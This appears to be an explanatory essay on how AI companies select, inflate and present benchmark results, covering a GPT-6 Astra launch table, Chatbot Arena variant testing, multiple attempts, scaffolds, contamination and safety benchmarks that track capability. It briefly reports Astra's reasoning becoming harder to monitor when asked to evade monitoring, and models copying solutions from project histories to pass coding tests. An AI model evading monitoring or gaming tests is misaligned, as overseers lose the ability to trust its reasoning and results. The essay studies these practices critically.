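OpenAI opened its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra with charts of five benchmarks, and Astra leads on all five. The full table further down has 40 rows and compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It includes no models from Meta, xAI or Chinese developers. The counts below cover only comparisons with other companies' models.

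| Group | Rows | Rows with a rival company's score | Rows where Astra leads those rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Professional | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | – |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 27 | 21 |

Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival company's score, ties in one and trails in five. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing those five, which include a broad index on which all three Anthropic models beat Astra.

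Still, 89 of the 160 cells for rival companies' models are empty. Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, has a score in 17 rows, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight. Some gaps have an innocent explanation. Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), an article on a French website. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. This is a reasonable way to treat a refusal, but a reader who skips the footnote won't learn that Anthropic's models were more cautious. The footnote also gives no reason for the missing Opus 5 and Gemini scores on those tests.

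The coding rows are the most complete. All scores are percentages except those in the last row.

| Coding test | Astra | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 19.1 | 37.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
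| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Internal database migration | 63.9 | – | 57.8 | 50.3 | – | 42.7 |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | – | 67.2 | 61.2 | 65.1 |

Terminal-Bench, where Astra leads by about two points, is the only coding test among the five that OpenAI charted at the top.

On DeepSWE, Astra is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini and 0.4 ahead of Opus 5. OpenAI told a reporter that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, so the three models are effectively tied.

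FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes to it. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction ending, "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its own coding product and that the company didn't tune the wording for the test. Astra still finished slightly behind Fable 5 in both rows.

The database migration test is OpenAI's own. Outsiders can't check it, and two rivals have no score.

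The last row is an index from Artificial Analysis, which published its own results on the day Astra launched. Fable 5.1 leads this index with 70 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), but OpenAI's table leaves out its score. OpenAI may not have had the number at launch, though a later version of the table still lacks it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with Astra on the same index. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless calls Astra "state-of-the-art" in software engineering.

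The scores in other rows come from several sources. For OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used Claude scores that the benchmark's creators had reproduced. For BenchCAD, a professional benchmark, it used Claude scores from a modified version of the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. For a health benchmark, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, it removed the six-hour limit for its own models and says this made little difference.

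The settings behind reported scores also differ. OpenAI reports each score as "the maximum at any effort", the best result across settings that control how much computing a model uses. Artificial Analysis scored Astra from 43 to 57 on one version of its general index, depending on the effort setting.

One of the largest leads depends partly on the scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions placed around a model during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran Astra with its own scaffold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the foundation behind the benchmark measured 63% for Astra with its standard scaffold. Astra was still far ahead of every other public model, but by much less than in the table.

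Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the figures kept changing. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while Fable 5.1's went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and in a later version back to 87.8%. Astra's lead therefore ranged from 9.8 to 19.6 points. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%.

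OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the numbers to reflect the available models as well as possible. Some of the changes helped its rivals, including by raising two Claude models' scores on the health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes were normal because test settings often shift in the last days before a launch, but he wants companies to report what changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card gives barely any detail about the hallucination test and omits the number of questions.

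OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but five of the six alignment rows have no score for any other company's model. The exception is a test of unsafe behaviour while operating a computer, on which Astra failed 2.4% of the time and the three Claude models failed between 9.5% and 18.3% of the time. The gap is large, and OpenAI used the same simple scaffold for every model to make the comparison fairer, but this is a single test that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

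OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked it to evade monitoring. The company discloses this in the text of the announcement but not in the table.

The Dutch edition has three academic rows that OpenAI's English table lacks, including an easier set of FrontierMath problems and Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The extra rows confirm that someone chose which ones to keep in English. They may be left over from an earlier draft, and nothing shows that OpenAI dropped them because of the results.

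### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Developers can also choose between different ways of scoring the same answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model can answer a question or respond that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one.

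The firm reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

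In fall 2026 the hallucination rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The number of wrong answers also depends on accuracy, so the first figure doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. A model that answers *a* questions out of 100 correctly and has a hallucination rate of *h* gives *h* × (100 − *a*) wrong answers. The accuracy levels in this table are invented.

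| Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 at a 59% rate | Wrong answers per 100 at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 11.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the model with the 59% rate knows more and gets 80% right, while the one with the 4% rate gets 50% right. The first gives almost six times as many wrong answers (11.8 against 2 per 100 questions), but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is still higher, at 68.2 against 48. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels out *k* right ones, the models tie when 80 − 11.8*k* = 50 − 2*k*, which gives a *k* of about 3. Someone looking up trivia would probably prefer the first model, but someone checking drug doses should prefer the second.

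The real results show a similar conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Those figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Anthropic could advertise the best net score, Google the lowest hallucination rate, and OpenAI a place near the top for knowledge, all from the same set of questions.

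A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer, and one that never attempts a question scores 0%. In Artificial Analysis' September standings, a different model led on each metric. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%), GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, and Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

The word "hallucination" can also mean different things. The 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own table probably comes from a test of false claims the model makes about its abilities. OpenAI describes such a test elsewhere in the announcement and says Astra did about three times better than its predecessor, which fits the table's 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier model. Neither figure can be compared with a hallucination rate for factual questions.

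Which model leads a broad index depends on what someone chose to include in it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the research institute Epoch AI's overall index but lost by 167 to 164 on its software index. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on one version of Artificial Analysis' general index, and Le Recul found the two tied at 53 on the next version.

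### Different products need different tests

Developers can reasonably reply that specialised products need different tests and that no announcement can list everything. Baack and colleagues' data partly support them. Their sample includes models that produce images, audio and video, and the counts in their appendix imply that up to 79 of the 231 benchmarks, about a third, concern such material. Readers should not expect an image generator and a coding assistant to appear in the same table. Where knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis itself advises choosing a model to suit the task, because performance varies by subject. OpenAI's table already had 40 rows, more than most customers would want.

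This reply is weaker for general-purpose models, which companies do present as rivals. It also can't explain why one developer calls LiveCodeBench a coding test in one release and something else in the next. Limited space doesn't explain an empty cell in a row the developer chose to print.

A new product can also justify reporting a new test, but the comparison may still be uneven. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. A buyer who cares about office work might find this more useful than another mathematics score. However, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had been used, so the two models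 weren't graded on quite the same set of tasks.

A developer could still choose which results to announce but make that choice easier to judge by repeating every row from its previous announcement, including those where it has fallen behind, and stating how many other tests it ran. Twenty published results from 22 tests are much stronger evidence than five from 50.

The argument that specialised models need different benchmarks is weakest for safety. A coding assistant and a general chatbot do different jobs, but people will try to misuse both, and both can mislead their users. Developers can answer that safety results belong in the model card, which is fair to readers who open it, but far more people see the announcement.

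## How test conditions raise a score

Besides choosing which results to announce, a developer can raise the scores themselves. It can test many versions of a model and publish the best score, give the model many attempts at each question, or let it compute for longer. It can also build better software around the model or train it on material similar to the test. Each of these practices has legitimate uses.

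### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Because the votes are only a sample, every score includes some luck.

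Suppose a developer privately tests several equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The score of a variant tested alone is right on average, but the highest of several scores usually belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score exceeds the true one by these amounts on average.

| Variants tested | Average gain (points) |
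|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The first few variants raise the score the most. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of votes between them, but on a crowded leaderboard 20 points can move it up several places.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena. They used data from 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find private tests, they also collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had made the anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic labs. Including variants on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta's total was 43.

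Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used Cohere's own models to measure the advantage. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies' scores is within the margin of error. That is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a random error of roughly 10 points, as in the example above. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of this random error.

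LMArena has the stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper describes it inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Testing more variants should increase the gain, so these figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena says the researchers picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, and it estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone probably adds between 10 and 20 points to the score of a developer that tests dozens of variants.

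LMArena also argues that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive, but the speed depends on how many arrive. If the site keeps the old votes in the average, a lucky 15-point gain halves once there are as many new votes as old ones, and falls to a tenth of its size only when there are nine times as many. By then, launch-day headlines will already have reported the higher score. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in.

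The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

Private testing is a legitimate way to develop a model. A company often has to choose among several candidates, and votes from real users are useful evidence. It could avoid the bias by choosing a model with one set of votes and publishing a score from a new set. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules, under which the site would publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

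### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the small print that Meta had tested an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". The public couldn't download that version.

In more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

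Chance differences among 27 equally good variants would be very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places. The experimental version really was better at winning votes, so collecting new votes wouldn't have corrected its score. LMArena's argument that large gains must come from "substantial model improvements" is therefore right only if anything that pleases its voters counts as an improvement.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model. LMArena also said it was updating its own rules. The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the existing rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". Simon Willison, a developer, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4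 on test sets.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If one variant scores 80 on conversation and 60 on coding, and another scores the reverse, a company that reports the better variant on each benchmark can list 80 for both, even though neither variant scores 80 on both.

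LeCun was a senior insider, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms to start his own company. His statement fits what LMArena found. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can use a different variant for each test without training any of them on the answers.

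### Many attempts at each question

A developer can also let one model answer each question many times. The score then depends on how the developer combines the answers.

Pass@k, the most lenient scoring rule, counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the model's chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 30% chance of getting a question right on each attempt would have about a 97% chance of passing it with ten attempts.

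Another rule, cons@k, takes the most common of the *k* answers. With 64 attempts at a question with two possible answers, this would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 95%, but lower it from 40% to about 5%. Voting works especially well in mathematics competitions because wrong answers tend to differ, so a correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts can easily be the most common.

xAI used this rule when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and called it the "world's smartest AI". Its chart for AIME 2025, the 30-problem mathematics test, set Grok 3 scores from 64 attempts beside a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the single-attempt scores as 86.6 for o3-mini-high, 82 for Grok 3 mini and 77.3 for Grok 3. OpenAI's model was therefore ahead when each had one attempt, though only by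 the equivalent of between one and three problems.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's practice. But OpenAI had mostly compared its own models with one another (Tech Edition, 2025). A company can reasonably show how much extra attempts raise its own model's score, but it needs to give a rival's model the same number of attempts before claiming a lead.

Giving a model multiple attempts is legitimate when users will get them too. A coding product might write ten solutions, run the project's tests on each and keep one that passes. Many attempts are also appropriate in a security test, because a real attacker can keep trying. But a pass@10 score would mislead a patient who asks a medical chatbot one question and can't tell which of ten answers is correct.

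Companies still use these methods. The podcast show notes for *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) list "parallel selection" for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and separate single-model and "Ultra" configurations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### More computation, better scaffolds and o3

A model that can compute for longer has time to try several approaches and check its work. A scaffold can help in similar ways, for example by running code, saving notes or sending errors back to the model. Small improvements add up on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 60% of the time. A scaffold that catches half the errors raises that to about 78% without changing the model.

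OpenAI's o3 shows how hard it can be to tell which of these changes produced a score. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, it reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, published its own results on April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch AI's figure was about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

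Epoch AI pointed out that the two tests may have used different problems, 180 in the older set and 290 in the newer one. This could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 solved problems. If the newer set contains the older one, apart from up to ten problems that Epoch AI has made public, a model with that score would get between 12% and 16% on the newer set even if it solved none of the added problems.

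The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that every released version of o3 used less computing power than the early version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use. OpenAI may well have reported its December score accurately, but a different system from the one customers bought in April produced that score.

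FrontierMath's funding added to the suspicion. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, but the public learned of OpenAI's involvement only around the time the company announced o3's record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the institute needed OpenAI's permission under its contract to disclose the funding. It asked before introducing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying, and Epoch AI admits that it should have been more open with them.

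Access to the problems doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, and OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who thought the score was "legit" but wouldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch's score was lower than 25%, but the model and the problems had both changed, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating either.

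FrontierMath has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, which was added in July 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. When Tier 4 launched, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that month and solved the last problem there that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. AI has clearly made progress in mathematics, but a score near 98% in 2026 doesn't settle whether the 25% announced in 2024 was a fair description of o3.

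Whether extra computation and a custom scaffold are appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack should use the best available scaffold and plenty of computation, because a determined attacker would. A company advertising a product should use settings customers can buy and state what they cost. When it compares its model with a rival's, it should give both the same budget. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is informative mainly because the scores with OpenAI's scaffold and with the standard one are both public.

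### Training on test material

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score by letting the model recall answers instead of working them out. It often happens by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are online. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that a developer who sees accuracy rise during training can't tell from that number whether the model has learned a skill or memorized the test.

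Companies can also train a model heavily on the type of task in a test without showing it the actual questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this "biased overtraining". Practising mathematics problems is a good way to get better at mathematics, so it is harder to say when such training becomes gaming. A useful check is whether the model also improves on other tests of the same skill.

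Singh and colleagues trained models on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena votes and conversations. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But two tests that rank ordinary models alike can still score a model differently if it was trained specially for one of them. The experiment is good evidence that this data helps on a similar test, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on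 the Arena itself.

Researchers have several ways to look for contamination:

- **Text overlap.** They search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes an audit that compared 6,072,160 training and validation examples from 309 tasks with the benchmarks used for evaluation. This method can miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't use it because companies keep their training data private.
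- **Membership inference.** They check whether a model finds a test question's exact wording suspiciously predictable, for instance compared with a paraphrase that means the same thing.
- **New questions.** They write new versions of the test after the developer has collected its training data. A large drop in the score suggests memorization, but the new questions may simply be harder.
- **Recall.** They give the model a fragment of a test item and ask for the rest. A long, exact answer is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training. A failure to recite it proves little, because a model can benefit from material it can't repeat word for word.

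### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used the recall method on its own coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 public Python projects and asked models to fix the code. To make the Verified version in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. Companies then widely cited the benchmark when they launched models.

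In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests were faulty. The company audited 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One test failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gave.

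These percentages apply only to the problems that o3 found hard, and come to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave only about 2.7 percentage points for honest improvement.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that introduced it.

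OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they had memorized. The models were GPT-5.2 Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one fix almost exactly when given only the problem's identification number.

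GPT-5 had access to the correct answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed the examples it published by hand. Those examples leave little doubt that all three models had been exposed to some of the material, but they don't show how many points each model gained. Comparing the models' scores could still be misleading if one had memorized more than another.

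OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which its contamination check had found fewer and milder problems. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which announced the withdrawal, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had identified 200 of the 731 tasks as faulty, and human engineers had identified 249.

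The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct answers, the highest possible score would have been about 73%, so some faults must have helped the models. OpenAI found some tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

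### When scores fall but rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks but still defends them. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, because models tend to rank similarly on other datasets even when their scores differ.

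The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Researchers had used the original test sets for almost ten years, so they had had ample opportunity to tune their models to them. The team followed the original procedures as closely as possible, including the instructions for the people who labelled the pictures.

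Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, stayed 64th on the ImageNet list. Near the top, though, the fourth-placed ImageNet model moved up to first.

Recht and colleagues split the drop in scores on the new test into three parts: tuning to the old test, differences between the old and new pictures, and random sampling error. The test sets were large enough to rule out sampling error as the main cause. Newer models lost the least, whereas tuning should have made them lose the most, because they came after more years of trial and error on the same pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points, while a much weaker one, which scored 85.6% on the old test, lost 12.5. The researchers concluded that the new pictures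 were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest new pictures, they almost exactly recovered the original ImageNet scores.

Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence that years of competition on a public test don't necessarily ruin its rankings. It applies less well to current language models, as Hardt says. The image models all learned from the same training set, whereas companies now train language models on different and mostly secret data, so a worse model can rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can also change the order of the leading models.

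Hardt's remedy for cramming is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that this works less well for reasoning, because the results depend heavily on which practice material the tester picks. It proposes a form of training that needs no separate practice set.

Even a stable ranking may not be enough for a safety decision. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Suppose a hospital will accept a chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of cases, and two models score 0.5% and 0.8% on a familiar test. If their true rates are 1.5% and 2.4%, the test has ranked them correctly, but the hospital should reject both.

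The Stanford researcher Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, similarly distinguishes between two uses of a benchmark. A developer can use one as a compass, which only has to point toward improvement, but deciding whether a system is safe to release takes a certificate, which requires the score itself to be meaningful. Koyejo adds that the two uses put different people at risk. A developer misled by a benchmark may waste a round of training, while an unsafe model can hurt people who had no say in its testing.

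Rankings can still help with some safety decisions. A buyer choosing between two models should usually prefer the one that does better on a relevant safety test under the same conditions. A developer could also argue that a new model is safe enough because it is no more capable of causing harm than one that people have used for a year without serious incidents. This argument depends on the older model's record as well as the ranking, and it doesn't work for a model more capable than anything released before.

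## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

A model's score on a safety test can also rise because the model has become more capable overall. For example, a larger model that knows more facts may score higher on a test of truthfulness, and the company that trained it could present this as progress in safety even if nobody there had worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*, and they tried to find out which safety benchmarks make it possible.

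Researchers measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability because arguments alone hadn't settled the question. For example, one can argue that resistance to trick inputs has little to do with intelligence, since clever people still fall for optical illusions, or that a smarter system generalises better and so makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Both arguments sound plausible, and the results were mixed. Some tests of resistance to trick inputs followed capability closely, while others didn't follow it at all.

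### Calculating the correlation

The researchers started with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, such as GSM8K's word problems and MedQA's medical exam questions. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This weighted sum, the first principal component, served as the capability score:

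capability score = *w*₁ × (result on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (result on test 12).

A single score summarizes a set of tests well only if results on them tend to rise and fall together, and these mostly did. The score captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

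Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing the order for any benchmark where a lower number meant a safer model. They compared the capability ranking with each safety ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here is the calculation for five invented models, where rank 1 is the lowest.

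| Model | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90.0% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 90.1% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 90.3% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 90.2% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 90.4% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With *n* models, the formula gives

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9.

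Five models are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance would produce a correlation that high about 4% of the time. With 26 models, chance is very unlikely to explain such a high correlation.

Ren and colleagues use mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, as a reference point for a high correlation. Those scores correlate at about 0.82. The capability tests in their study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

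They also estimated the computation used to train 21 of the chat models and correlated it with the safety scores. The results were usually similar. A developer could therefore expect to raise many of these scores just by using more computation in training.

### Which safety tests track capability

The correlations for chat models varied enormously, sometimes between two tests of the same quality.

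| Quality | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Ethics | ETHICS, recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI, behaviour in text adventure games | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
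| Bias | Discrim-Eval, decisions such as approving a loan | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, in biology, chemistry and hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

(The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, instead of the capability score.)

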